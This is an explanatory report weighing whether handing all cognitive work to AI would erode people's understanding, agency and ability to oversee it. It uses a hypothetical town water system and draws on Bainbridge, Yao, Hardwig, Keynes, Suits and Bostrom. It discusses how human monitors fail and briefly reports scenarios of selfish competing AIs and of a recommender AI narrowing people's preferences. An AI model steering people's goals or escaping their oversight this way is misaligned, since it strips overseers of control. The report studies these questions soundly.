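# Would a world where AI does all the cognitive work erode human agency and the understanding needed to oversee it?

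## The claim and its five premises

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does much of the cognitive work that people used to do, such as writing software, analysing data and drafting plans. If it keeps improving, people may hand over nearly all such work, including science, engineering and the decisions of firms and governments. Some writers on AI risk argue that people in such a world would stop understanding how things work, lose the ability to check them, and therefore lose control of their future. Others reply that abundance and leisure would be enough for a good life, and that nobody needs to understand machinery that serves them well. In this report, the first view is the loss argument and the second is the abundance argument. Each combines several claims without separating them, which makes both hard to test.

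### Terms, and a town with a water system

In a hypothetical town, AI designs, runs and repairs the water system. It chooses the source, sets the chemical doses, schedules the pumps and plans which mains to replace, and its robots dig the trenches. The water is clean and cheap. Unlike the digging, the choosing and planning are cognitive work, which is work that produces knowledge, a design, a plan or a decision.

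Delegation means handing a task to another agent and relying on the result. A town has delegated the chlorine dose to an AI if the AI's figure goes straight to the pumps, but not if an engineer only asks the AI for a second opinion. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero stress in the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that delegation assigns authority and responsibility along with the labour, so somebody has to answer for the outcome.

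Verification, which is easy to confuse with understanding, establishes that a piece of work is correct, whether or not anyone knows why. Suppose the AI adds phosphate to the water because it forms a film inside old lead pipes that keeps the lead out. A resident can verify this work by sending a sample to a laboratory and getting back a low lead reading. Knowing about the film gives a resident some understanding, enough to explain the dose, adapt it if the town switches to a more corrosive river, and suspect trouble before a bad reading arrives.

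Oversight means monitoring, judging, correcting or stopping what an AI system does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarizes the European Union's AI Act as requiring overseers to watch for anomalies, avoid trusting the system too readily, interpret its outputs, and be able to override or reverse them.

Agency is the practical ability of people, alone or through institutions, to set goals, challenge decisions and change arrangements. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it in similar words and adds that people can have agency without supervising every action or understanding every component. The townspeople have agency if their council can choose to spend more on taste, get an answer when it disputes a plan, and put another operator in charge.

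### The argument

The loss argument has five premises.

1. People will delegate nearly all cognitive work, because AI does it better and more cheaply.
2. People who do not do the work lose their understanding of it, or never gain one.
3. Directing and checking the work takes that understanding.
4. People who cannot direct or check what governs their lives have lost an agency that matters.
5. The loss is hard to reverse.

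In the town, it might happen like this. For ten years, the people who used to run the plant still work in the office and sometimes question a dose. Then they retire, and nobody replaces them because the AI's record is better than theirs was. Thirty years on, the AI proposes abandoning the reservoir and drawing on a deep aquifer. The council votes yes, as it always does, though no member can tell whether the plan is good and the council can't find anyone to hire who could.

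The argument then draws two conclusions, and either could be true without the other. The first is that the town is unsafe, because if the aquifer plan rests on a mistake or serves a goal the townspeople would reject, nobody will catch it. This depends mostly on premise 3, since people can correct an error only if they can detect it. The second, which depends on premise 4, is that the townspeople lead worse lives even if this plan and every later one is excellent.

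*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) is the closest published version of the whole argument, and it treats the loss of agency and the loss of understanding together. In its story, people start by delegating their emails to AI. Companies then automate whole departments because their rivals do. Business becomes too fast for people to follow, which gives them a reason to hand over still more of it, and they are left with few incentives to learn anything. The result is a humanity that "is not flourishing and is no longer in effective control". In this story, human ignorance leads to catastrophe only because competition has also produced AIs with selfish traits.

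The survey *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes two separate harms from weakened human faculties. The loss threatens the value of human society as it now exists, and it could lead people to mismanage dangerous technologies they have inherited. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) is mostly about the first harm. It imagines an AI that spares people the fatigue of deciding what to eat, whom to date and how to vote, and turns them into "happy slaves".

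### Where the idea came from

E. M. Forster described most of this in his 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. People live in underground cells, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. Its designers are dead. They left full directions, and each successor has mastered a portion, but nobody understands the whole. When the music starts to go wrong, listeners complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair. Then the listeners get used to the faulty music, as they get used to mouldy artificial fruit and bath water that stinks. When the beds fail to appear, the Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, and some time later everything stops. The story is not evidence that any of this would happen, but its order of events is worth remembering, because people stop treating defects as something they could act on well before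 the collapse.

The economist John Maynard Keynes was more hopeful in 1930. He expected growing wealth to free people from necessary work and leave them with the problem of using their leisure well.

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), took the worry from fiction to real process plants and flight decks, where designers automate what they can and leave a human operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The more advanced the control system, the more may depend on that operator, who gets less and less practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth actions. After years of monitoring, the same person may set it oscillating, and will be unable to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. Knowledge also fades, because people recall what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves only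 by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching without practice is not retained. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Watching is no easier, and Bainbridge calls the monitor's task impossible. She cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not attend to a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. A deeper difficulty is that when a computer takes more factors into account than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear how far to trust that judgement if engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

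This strongly supports premises 2 and 3 in the setting it came from, a plant with an operator on shift. It doesn't measure how fast a whole society would forget, and it was later writers who extended it to AI. Mitchell and colleagues apply it to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, and add that people who learn a task with an agent's help may never acquire the skill. Deskilling, strictly, is the loss of a skill one had, so it could happen to the retired engineers in the town but not to their grandchildren, who never had the skill.

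The word "enfeeblement" came later. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, credits it to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that people might lose the know-how to maintain their own civilization and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". In a later essay, *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) linked the worry to Forster. He assumes there, for the sake of argument, that researchers can build machines that reliably serve human interests. Such machines might hold back because people need exertion. But Russell observes that exertion is tiring, and that people may design machines a little more helpful than is good for them.

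Later writers use the word in different senses. For Critch and Krueger it covers bodily as well as mental weakness, and they want societies to track attention span, numeracy, literacy and working memory to detect any decline. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use it for an erosion of know-how that leaves humanity unable to govern itself, and list it among "speculative hazards". *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and taxonomy of AI risks, includes people who are "cognitively enfeebled" in its entry on lost agency, alongside people who merely feel disempowered. Rousse thinks all talk of lost knowledge misses the main loss, that of the capacity to care, which means finding that something matters, putting it into words, committing to it without guarantees and looking after it with others. These are different losses, so evidence of one is not evidence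 of the others. For example, someone can score well on numeracy and have no say over the water supply, or know nothing about pumps and care a great deal about the town.

People had already delegated some cognitive work to AI by late 2026. In August, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that firms were increasingly deploying AI agents at scale. *Our Servants Will Do That For Us* (Borretti, 2026), published the same month, described software firms where AI wrote the code and engineers directed it, and said mathematicians were going through the same change about a year behind.

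### Where the replies attack

Premise 1 is a forecast based on how buyers and competitors behave. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a firm that keeps its human staff to a clothing company that keeps its manual looms. Borretti adds that no natural line separates drudgery from meaningful work, so a technology general enough to remove one also removes the other. On this account, people value the human element in their own jobs, but as customers they mostly want the result. Borretti writes a buyer's choice as a weighted sum, $u(x) = \sum_a \alpha_a x_a$, where $x_a$ is how well an option does on some aspect (price, speed, trust, a human being involved) and $\alpha_a$ is how much the buyer cares about that aspect. If human involvement scores 1 for a person and 0 for a machine, the buyer picks the person only when the weight on it exceeds the machine's combined advantage on everything else, and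 that advantage grows every year. Borretti concedes that nobody yet knows how much weight buyers give human involvement in art or conversation. The sum also leaves out law, since a town can require a licensed engineer's signature whatever the price.

The usual reply to premise 2 is that some residents would still learn hydraulics for pleasure, without an incentive. Bainbridge's point about feedback weakens this reply, because hobbyists who never touch the plant never find out which of their ideas about it are wrong. Simulators would help, and Bainbridge recommends either these or a period of hands-on control in each shift, but warns that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether people who learn without responsibility would understand the plant well enough to be useful in a crisis.

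Against premise 3, defenders of delegation say that checking is easier than doing, and that AI can help with the checking. How far this is true depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues class mathematical proofs and formally verified code as highly verifiable, since a machine can check them. They class open-ended research as hard to verify, so whoever delegates it must either trust the agent or have its work laboriously reviewed. They also separate tasks that people can undo from tasks they cannot. The town's lead reading is easy to check. It may take forty years to find out whether the aquifer plan worked, and reversing the vote would not refill the aquifer. For such cases researchers hope for scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided, usually with the help of other AI. Bainbridge's old question about who notices when the alarm system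 has stopped working applies to these AI checkers too. The defenders' reply succeeds if the chain of checkers ends in something people can check for themselves.

One objection to premise 4 is that people don't need agency when a service is reliable. Most people don't mind being unable to run a sewage works, for example. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, accepts that modern life already depends on specialists, and that a person can give up a routine calculation without losing anything important. Yao places the serious loss at the point where people can no longer explain, contest or repair the work done in their name. Read this way, premise 4 is more about institutions than about what any individual knows. Residents who know nothing about the pumps keep their agency as long as someone accountable to them understands how the pumps work, and the premise starts to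 apply when no such person is left.

Against premise 5, people could relearn lost skills from records or from AI tutors, and Yao agrees that patient tutoring is one way AI can widen agency. Forster's "full directions" are a reason to doubt that records would be enough, and if a tutor shares the errors of the system that runs the water supply, its pupils will learn those errors too. In support of the premise, *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), which sorts 8,356 scenarios of harm from AI agents at work, describes deskilling as gradual and easy to miss until it is too late to reverse. But these are scenarios, not actual cases, and they show only how a loss might escape notice. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who claims the loss would be permanent must explain why recovery would stay out of reach, not merely point to a long decline. Premise 5 claims only that the loss would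 be hard to reverse. That could mean a generation of retraining, which may be bad enough for a town that needs water within days.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nearly all cognitive work goes to AI | Usage data and surveys; the record in software and mathematics | Whether the trend runs to the end |
| 2. Understanding goes with it | Controlled experiments on learning and skill; professions that automated early; lives without necessary work | What happens over generations |
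| 3. Checking takes understanding | Studies of human overseers; the AI-written proofs of 2026 | Whether findings from tasks with a right answer carry over to plans and policies |
| 4. The lost agency matters | Philosophical argument; lives without necessary work; surveys of what people want | Whether contentment is the right test |
| 5. The loss is hard to reverse | Economic models of knowledge and checking; attempts by professions to recover a skill | Whether the models' assumptions hold |

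Premise 4 is the only one that data can inform but never settle. A survey might find the whole town happy with its water and untroubled by the council's votes. A defender of the abundance argument would conclude that nothing is wrong, but a reader of Forster would see the town's contentment as a sign of the problem.

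## Why dependence on a reliable AI could still be a loss

If the town's AI might make mistakes, people have a reason to keep an eye on it. But that reason weakens as the AI improves, so it can't support premise 4, which says that people who can't direct or check what governs their lives have lost something even when all goes well. A fair test of the premise is to suppose that the AI never gets a dose wrong, leaks anyone's data or favours one street over another, and then ask whether anything is still missing.

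### An AI that never makes a mistake

Yao builds an argument on this supposition. Yao calls an AI "perfect" if, once people have given it a goal, constraints and a role, it picks effective means, avoids errors of fact, privacy, safety and bias, and can explain how each output follows from the goal. By stipulation, it has no authority to decide which goals to pursue, whose interests count, what kinds of dependence are acceptable or who answers for the result. In the town, the AI can work out the cheapest way to keep lead below a given level, but the council still has to choose the level and decide whether low cost matters more than taste or the health of the river.

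A critic could challenge that stipulation, because an AI that is so good at means might be good at ends too, and a council that let it choose might get better ones. Yao answers that a decision also needs legitimacy, which comes from proper procedures and responsiveness to the people it affects rather than from accuracy. For example, an agency might classify every benefit claim correctly while claimants have no way to challenge the rule behind the classification. This argument will persuade anyone who thinks people have a right to a say in the rules they live under, but not someone who judges authority purely by results, and the idealization doesn't rule out that second view.

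Yao then separates three things that people confuse when they call something obsolete. A task is obsolete when few people need to do it, like grinding grain or calculating with logarithm tables. A skill is obsolete when the technique is no longer worth teaching, though skills rarely become completely obsolete. A doctor who never calculates a risk by hand still has to notice when a figure is implausible. A way of forming judgement is obsolete only if nobody needs what the practice taught. Suppose the council used to spend an evening each spring arguing over which mains to replace. The AI now produces a better list in a second, so the council no longer needs the evening to make one. But new members also learned there which streets flooded, what the old members regretted, and how to tell a good reason from one that is just argued loudly.

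Yao calls the loss of such practices "capacity dissolution", a breakdown in the relation between an output, the people who rely on it and the practice that lets someone answer for it. Unlike deskilling, it can happen even when specialists keep all their skills and a formal right of appeal exists. Yao lists five capacities that people need at different stages of handing over work.

| Capacity | What it involves | How the town could lose it with perfect water |
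|---|---|---|
| End-setting | Stating and revising goals, and noticing when a measure has displaced a purpose | The council adopts whatever targets the AI lists first |
| Reason-giving | Connecting a decision to considerations that other people can test | Officials read out the AI's explanation and can't answer a follow-up question |
| Contestability | Asking who benefits, who bears the burden and what remedy exists, with the standing to get an answer | Residents can file complaints, but no complaint ever changes a plan |
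| Refusal and revision | Saying no, and being able to rebuild the practice afterwards | The council may switch the AI off but has no other way to run the pumps |
| Participation | Taking part in shared practices where people learn to judge | The spring meeting disappears |

Yao offers these as a minimum set that follows from what delegation requires, not as a scale that anyone has validated.

Yao takes the example of a university research essay, which teachers set to find out whether students can judge sources. AI can now search, summarize and draft, so a good essay no longer shows that the student judged the sources. Yao suggests that the institution write down what has changed, which capacity the old task exercised, who needs that capacity, how the new task will preserve it, and what would show that the new task is failing. In the new task, students justify their main choices of source,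 compare an AI-generated claim with its primary source, and answer an objection they haven't seen before. If the essays get better but students repeatedly can't defend their sources, or can't revise the argument when the evidence changes, the institution should change the task again or bring back guided practice.

This case is easy for Yao because the essay was only ever for the student's benefit, whereas people need the water that a water system supplies. The essay is a better comparison for the council's vote. A yes vote used to be a sign that somebody had weighed the plan, as an essay was a sign that a student had thought about the subject. If members now approve everything, their votes are no longer evidence of judgement, however good the plans are.

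### How good service can narrow what people want

Yao leaves the choice of goals with people and worries that they may get out of practice. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that the AI's help would itself change those goals. They criticize intent alignment, the common standard under which an AI system is safe if it does what people intend. People's wants depend partly on what happens around them, so a system that keeps trying to satisfy those wants can also change them. Simple, predictable wants are easier to satisfy, so optimization will tend towards actions that simplify what people want. This can happen without the AI deceiving anyone or seeking power.

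Mitelut and colleagues define a person's agency at time $t$ as a sum over the goals open to them, $F_t = \sum_i f(g_{i,t})$, where $f$ rates goal $g_i$ by what it would add to the person's well-being and by how able the person is to achieve it. A plain sum would let a large gain on one goal make up for the complete loss of another. After each action $a$, they therefore multiply each goal's new rating by a weight $U_i(a)$, which is 1 if the rating held steady or rose and a penalty value $\zeta_i$ if it fell. An intent-aligned system picks the action it expects the person to approve of most, without separately accounting for lost options. Mitelut and colleagues want it to maximize approval plus the weighted agency score of everyone the action affects.

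Their simulations test how little influence it takes. In the simplest one, a simulated person chooses at random among four actions that give rewards of 1, 4, 10 and 100 with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so each is worth 1 on average. An AI observes 10,000 choices and keeps a running estimate of each action's value. It should rate the actions equally, but over ten runs it ranked them top 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, respectively, because luck shifts the estimates for some actions more than others.

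The paper then let the person's valuations drift at random, as anyone's tastes might, and all four options stayed in use. Next it added an AI that recommends the action it estimates the person values most, and assumed that the AI also slightly raises that action's value to the person. The nudge was 1/200 the size of the random drift, yet within 10,000 steps a single action had crowded out the rest. An AI that knew only the person's starting values still narrowed the choice, though less. A hard cap on how far the AI could shift any value kept the options open, a result the paper calls trivial.

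Rough arithmetic shows why such a small nudge matters. Random pushes of typical size $s$ mostly cancel, adding up to about $s\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ steps. A push of $s/200$ that always favours the same action adds up to $ns/200$. After 10,000 steps, the random pushes total about $100s$ and the nudge totals $50s$, and from there the nudge grows faster. The result therefore assumes that recommendations change what people value, in the same direction every time. The simulations don't test that assumption, and real people get bored, resent advice and copy their friends.

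The result also partly supports the other side, because the simulated person left with a single option collected much more reward than the person without an AI. Someone who cares only about satisfaction would call that a success. The paper can call it a loss only because it defines well-being to include having open options. It also concedes in a footnote that an AI that chose people's goals for them might be safer and better for well-being than one that follows their intentions.

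People could become less able to set their own ends even if AI never nudged them. Matuschak (2024), in *What's worth learning if we have AGI?* (artificial general intelligence), gives the example of a composer who starts a cello concerto without knowing what it should be and finds out by trying themes and noticing how they sound. Matuschak says engineering, city planning and medicine are similar, because much of the work is finding out what the problem is. On this view, the council can't hand over all the means and still set the ends, because its members learn what they want from the water system partly by working through plans for it. The argument doesn't apply to tasks with a definite right answer, such as translating a program from one language to another, and Matuschak is unsure whether it applies to the hard sciences. This seems a better reason to worry about end-setting than the simulations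 are, because anyone who has planned a kitchen will recognize the experience of working out what they want as they plan.

### Losing practice at being responsible

Moral judgment may take practice as well. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, follows Aristotle in holding that nobody is born honest or brave. People become honest by telling the truth many times, at first under the guidance of someone who already is, until they can judge whom to tell, when and how much. Virtue requires this moral skill but also something more, because a skilled person may act well only when it benefits them. Weapons that act on their own take away soldiers' chances to learn restraint, and Vallor calls the result moral deskilling. On this account, the risk remains even if a human stays "on the loop", supervising a system that acts by itself.

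Vallor gives two reasons why this would matter even if the weapons hit only the right targets. The first is an analogy with crafts. People regret the loss of handicraft even when factories can supply the goods, because they think it good that humans can make beautiful and useful things, and moral skill is worth far more. This analogy will do little to persuade readers who don't regret the loss of handicraft. The second reason is stronger. Perfect targeting would not replace soldiers' efforts to live up to an ideal of conduct. Those efforts let civilians and even enemies see the soldiers as members of a shared moral community, which makes a lasting peace possible afterwards.

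Vallor treats whether a given technology deskills people as an empirical question, and observes that computers so far seem to have raised skills as much as lowered them. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by changing individual character. For example, the members of a town council could all be decent people but no longer have a procedure for settling hard cases.

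Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, applies a similar worry to a whole civilization. A moral agent can take responsibility for what it does. Others can benefit or harm a moral patient, and owe it duties, but it doesn't set or pursue moral goals of its own. Adults are both, though Danaher thinks the balance shifts because agency, like a muscle, weakens without exercise. He argues that anything that suppresses moral agency threatens the foundational values of modern societies, and that current trends in AI will suppress it. He supports the first claim by pointing out that liberal rights presuppose people who can direct their own lives, and that much moral progress has consisted in recognizing slaves, women and others as agents.

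The claim about trends depends on several parts of life changing together. Nobody need mind losing the chance to exercise agency by driving, and the time saved might go to something better. Danaher worries that people could lose such chances in work, government and private life all at once. A basic income would replace wages, but it would also make people recipients of a benefit instead of producers of something others value. In government, an official who denies someone welfare because an algorithm flagged fraud, without being able to understand or question the flag, is little more than a "rubber stamp". In private life, people already let software choose their dates and urge them to exercise. The argument about private life is the weakest, since someone who uses a dating app still decides whom to see, and Danaher admits that some agency remains.

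In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, Chan replies that Danaher has to defend two assumptions, that AI will be friendly rather than destroy people and that people will largely give in to the temptation to over-rely on it. The first holds if the AI is stipulated to be perfect. The second is a prediction about behaviour, which Danaher bases on trends visible in the 2010s.

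### What understanding adds to a true belief

A resident who reads "the water is safe" on the AI's display has a true belief, and the AI's record gives them good reason to hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) explains why many philosophers think the resident still lacks understanding. Anyone can look outside and know that it is raining without knowing why it rains or when it will stop. Understanding is harder to get and consists in grasping connections, such as seeing that the coffee spilled because a knee jostled the table. Grimm's *The Value of Understanding* traces the idea to the Greek word *episteme*, which several scholars think means the good of seeing how the parts of the world are related.

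The philosopher Robert Nozick added, as the encyclopedia reports, that understanding places a thing in a network of possibilities, including things that never happen. The resident who knows about the film inside the lead pipes has this advantage over the one who has only the safe reading. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig argues that understanding is worth more than any of its parts, such as truth or justification, while knowledge is not worth more than its parts. If he is right, the second resident lacks something valuable even if they never need it.

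A perfect AI would remove much of the practical value of understanding, because it would detect any change in the river and adjust the dose. But understanding would still help people know what their options are. The town could coat its lead pipes or dig them up and replace them, and the right choice depends partly on how much disruption people will accept now for the sake of their grandchildren. A resident who doesn't know that the pipes could be replaced won't ask for it.

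### Everyone already depends on experts

The strongest objection to premise 4 is that if depending on experts we can't check is no loss, then depending on an AI that is better than any expert can't be a loss either. For example, nobody can make a pencil alone. The person who fells the tree can't mine the graphite, and the miner can't make the paint. People have depended on each other like this for centuries without feeling controlled by the things they can't make.

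Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layperson can rationally believe something because an expert does, even if the layperson hasn't done the research, perhaps never could, can't assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. In his view, the belief is rational because the layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for it. If such beliefs were irrational, he argues, so would be most beliefs in any complex culture, and the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be. He adds that people who insisted on thinking everything through for themselves would end up with crude and untested opinions.

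Experts are in the same position. Hardwig's example is a 99-author physics paper on charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. No single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment. Many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number, and they couldn't have revised the theory they were testing. Most theorists couldn't have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

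The objection is even stronger if the AI is perfect. Hardwig allows laypeople to refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues, but a flawless AI would never give them these reasons to refuse. So the objection succeeds on matters of fact. A resident who overruled the AI about the chemistry of lead would be making a mistake, and not knowing hydraulics is no worse than not knowing how to mine graphite.

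Defenders of premise 4 can reply that today some human understands each part and other people can question that human, whereas full delegation could leave no human who understands it. This reply has to rest on something other than rational belief, because an AI that has the evidence would meet Hardwig's requirement that a chain of appeals to authority end with someone who has it. The layperson's belief would then be as rational as before.

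Hardwig's conclusion offers a better basis for thinking that dependence could be a loss. He holds that either individuals can know things without having the evidence or fully understanding them, or the 99 physicists know their result only as a community. On the community reading, people collectively know how to make pencils and measure particles, though no one person does. If AI did all the cognitive work, they would collectively know neither, unless the community includes the AI, and humanity as a whole would rely on AI as a layperson now relies on experts. The dependence would also be one-way, whereas today the physicist relies on the plumber and the plumber on the doctor, so nearly everyone has some knowledge that others need.

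The value of being able to question experts is less clear. Hardwig thinks a layperson may raise an objection but must let the expert decide whether it is any good, which makes questioning sound like a formality. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees that experts depend on one another but rejects the claim that laypeople have no evidence of their own. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) goes further and cites the AIDS activist group ACT-UP as a case of outsiders challenging credentialed experts. On this account, such challenges can succeed even in highly technical fields, though they probably take much organization and hard work and stay within a very narrow area. If an AI were flawless, challenges to its facts would always fail, and activists would have to challenge the goals instead, such as which patients to treat first.

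Suppose one engineer in the town still understands the water system, and nobody has consulted them for ten years. When the engineer dies, the water stays the same, but the council loses the chance to hear from someone other than the AI, who might have mentioned a plan the AI hadn't listed. That option can be valuable even if unused, though if the AI is flawless, it helps only in disputes about goals. One expert may not be enough even for that. Yao's standard requires someone who can connect a resident's question to reasons and remedies, someone independent enough to challenge the system, and a resident with the standing to make them do so. The arrangement fails when everyone assumes that somebody else still understands the work.

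### Whether an AI that explains itself would be enough

An AI that answered any question, at any hour and at any level, would be more approachable than most engineers. Yao accepts that AI can make reasons easier to find, produce counterarguments and translate expert language. If people lacked only access to reasons, this help would be enough.

Someone still has to grasp the explanations. Many philosophers think one person can pass knowledge directly to another by telling them, but can't pass on understanding this way, because the listener has to see the connections. Hardwig admits he struggled so badly with calculus that he might never grasp the evidence for relativity, however hard he tried. People can also be wrong about whether they have understood. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel warned that a poor explanation can satisfy the person who asked for it, and Henk de Regt has since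 argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. A perfect AI wouldn't give poor explanations, but a resident could accept a good one without understanding it. To find out, someone has to change the case and see whether the resident can cope, as Yao's unseen objection does for students.

Matuschak asks how anyone would learn to recognize the patterns in a field if an AI solved every problem from start to finish. Yao answers by distinguishing scaffolding from replacement. The same AI tutor could ask the resident to predict what a more corrosive river will do to the lead level and then correct the prediction, or it could just supply the figure. So an AI that explains itself can close the gap in understanding for people who put in the work, but there may be few such people in a town where nothing depends on that work.

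Explaining a plan to people doesn't give them any power over it. If the council can get a perfect account of the aquifer scheme but has no other way to obtain water, it is no freer to reject the scheme. Institutions should give it that freedom by keeping a fallback and making sure objections can change what happens.

### What follows, and what only evidence can show

If people ought to have a real say over the ends that AI serves, and can keep that say only by practising it, it follows that full delegation to even a flawless AI could leave them worse off. Defenders of the abundance argument have to deny one of those two claims, because the AI's accuracy doesn't refute either. The case for premise 4 is strong for choosing ends and changing arrangements, but much weaker for understanding the machinery, because people can safely leave most knowledge of pumps to someone else.

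The practice might not disappear, and Yao says explicitly that the paper makes no predictions or measurements. People with their days free might take up local politics with enthusiasm. The spring meeting about the mains could then last a week, with more residents arguing about what the town wants than ever attended when they had jobs.

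## Why abundance and leisure might be enough

The abundance argument comes from economists and philosophers who wrote about lives of leisure long before anyone could build AI to make them possible. In its strongest form, the argument is that people value most work for what it brings, so they would lose little if a machine brought the same things. Work also uses up time and energy they need for what they value for its own sake, such as friendship, play, beauty and finding things out. A society rich enough to stop working could therefore give people better lives than any society so far, even if nobody in it understood the machines it depended on.

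### Shorter hours

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would rise four- to eightfold in a century, which takes growth of only about 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He distinguished absolute needs from relative ones. People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever their neighbours have, and enough wealth can satisfy those needs. Relative needs are wishes to be better off than others, and they may have no limit because they rise as everyone gets richer. Keynes expected people to satisfy their absolute needs and then turn to other purposes. No technology could satisfy everyone's relative needs, because not everyone can come first in a contest, as Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025).

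Keynes saw the wealthy as an early example of how everyone else might live with more leisure, and they discouraged him. He thought most of those with an independent income but no duties or ties had "failed disastrously" to find a use for their free time. He feared a general nervous breakdown, and suggested delaying the problem by sharing the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) calls the forecast of a fifteen-hour week quite wrong, because few people work so little and much of the extra leisure has come as longer retirement.

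The philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *In Praise of Idleness*, was more confident. He imagined an invention that lets pin-makers make twice as many pins when people want no more pins than before. In a sensible world, he argued, the pin-makers would all work four hours instead of eight. Instead, half lose their jobs and the rest still work eight hours, which creates the same amount of leisure but makes everybody miserable. He blamed this on the belief that work is virtuous, which he thought the powerful had taught to the people who worked for them.

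Russell conceded that using leisure well takes education. But he thought people watched films and football because work had tired them out, and that rested people would choose more active pleasures. He credited the old leisure class with nearly all of civilization, including the sciences, but acknowledged that for every Darwin it produced tens of thousands of country gentlemen who thought about nothing more intelligent than fox-hunting. He argued that a four-hour workday would let anyone curious about science pursue it, and guessed that at least 1% of people would spend their spare time on matters of public importance.

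If Russell was right, that casts doubt on premise 2, because people with free time might understand more than tired workers do. But he still imagined people working four hours a day, and he expected their ideas about economics or government to grow out of their jobs. Keynes imagined a three-hour workday. In both worlds people still do work such as running the waterworks, so neither writer had to ask what happens to oversight when people no longer do any of it.

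### Games as something to strive for

In *The Grasshopper*, a dialogue first published in 1978, Bernard Suits imagines a world with no necessary work. He defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers, for example, want the ball in the hole but agree to get it there with a club, because carrying it would not be golf. In Suits's Utopia, machines meet every need, so there is nothing left to strive for. Games are the only activity in which people can still work towards a goal and enjoy the work for itself. Liam Mitchell recounts in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* that the inhabitants might build houses by hand for the challenge or do science as a game.

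Erspamer and Ridge (2021), in *Are there really games in Utopia?*, found a contradiction in this. Suits says the rules of a game make players use less efficient means, and he counts means as inefficient only if they use up more of something limited. But nothing is limited in Utopia, so playing golf with a club wastes nothing and doesn't count as a game. Suits held elsewhere that games create their own scarcity, as poker makes aces scarce. Erspamer and Ridge answer that aces are scarce only for someone trying to win at poker, and the rules can't forbid an easier way of winning at poker because there isn't one. They suggest using the philosopher Thomas Hurka's definition of games, which is based on difficulty instead of inefficiency. A hole-in-one is hard however rich the golfer is, so under this definition people could still play games in Utopia.

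A reviewer of *The Grasshopper*, writing online in 2018, doubts that games would be the only thing left to do, since learning an instrument doesn't seem to be a game. This helps the abundance argument, which needs plenty of worthwhile activities, whether or not they are all games.

Suits's own ending is a harder problem for defenders of abundance. His utopians decide that lives spent only on games are scarcely worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are worth more than houses built by computers, and eventually they outlaw the computers' houses, which makes carpentry and science necessary again. A defender of abundance could argue that people who miss being needed can arrange to be needed. But they can do so only if they still have the power to stop the machines and somebody still knows how to build a house. This solution therefore depends on the agency and skill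 that, according to the loss argument, people would lose.

Danaher, whose worry about moral passivity came up earlier, argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that work is bad for most people most of the time and that society should hasten its end. He also grants that automating the rest of life would threaten people in five ways. It could block human achievement, make the world so opaque that people become superstitious about technology, monopolize their attention, undermine their autonomy, and turn them into passive recipients of well-being. These threats make up a large part of the loss argument. His preferred remedy is a retreat into games and virtual worlds, where people can still take on challenges. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about achievement, but it doesn't make the real world any less opaque, since someone who excels in a virtual world may know nothing about the machines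 that run it.

### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) considers a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. As Hammerton (2024) explains in a review, Bostrom distinguishes shallow from deep redundancy. Redundancy is shallow when AI has taken over the jobs but people still have reasons to do things for themselves. An engineer who has lost a job can still run to keep fit and study to learn Greek. Bostrom's answer to shallow redundancy is a culture that educates people for leisure and encourages hobbies, the arts, sport, nature and conversation.

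Deep redundancy removes the engineer's remaining reasons to exercise or study. Tiny robots could keep the engineer fit during sleep, and an AI could edit knowledge of Greek directly into the engineer's brain. A child might be better off with a robot nanny. According to a review in the magazine Arena, Bostrom finds that many activities people think they value for their own sake are partly means to something else, and lose their appeal once a person's effort no longer helps achieve it.

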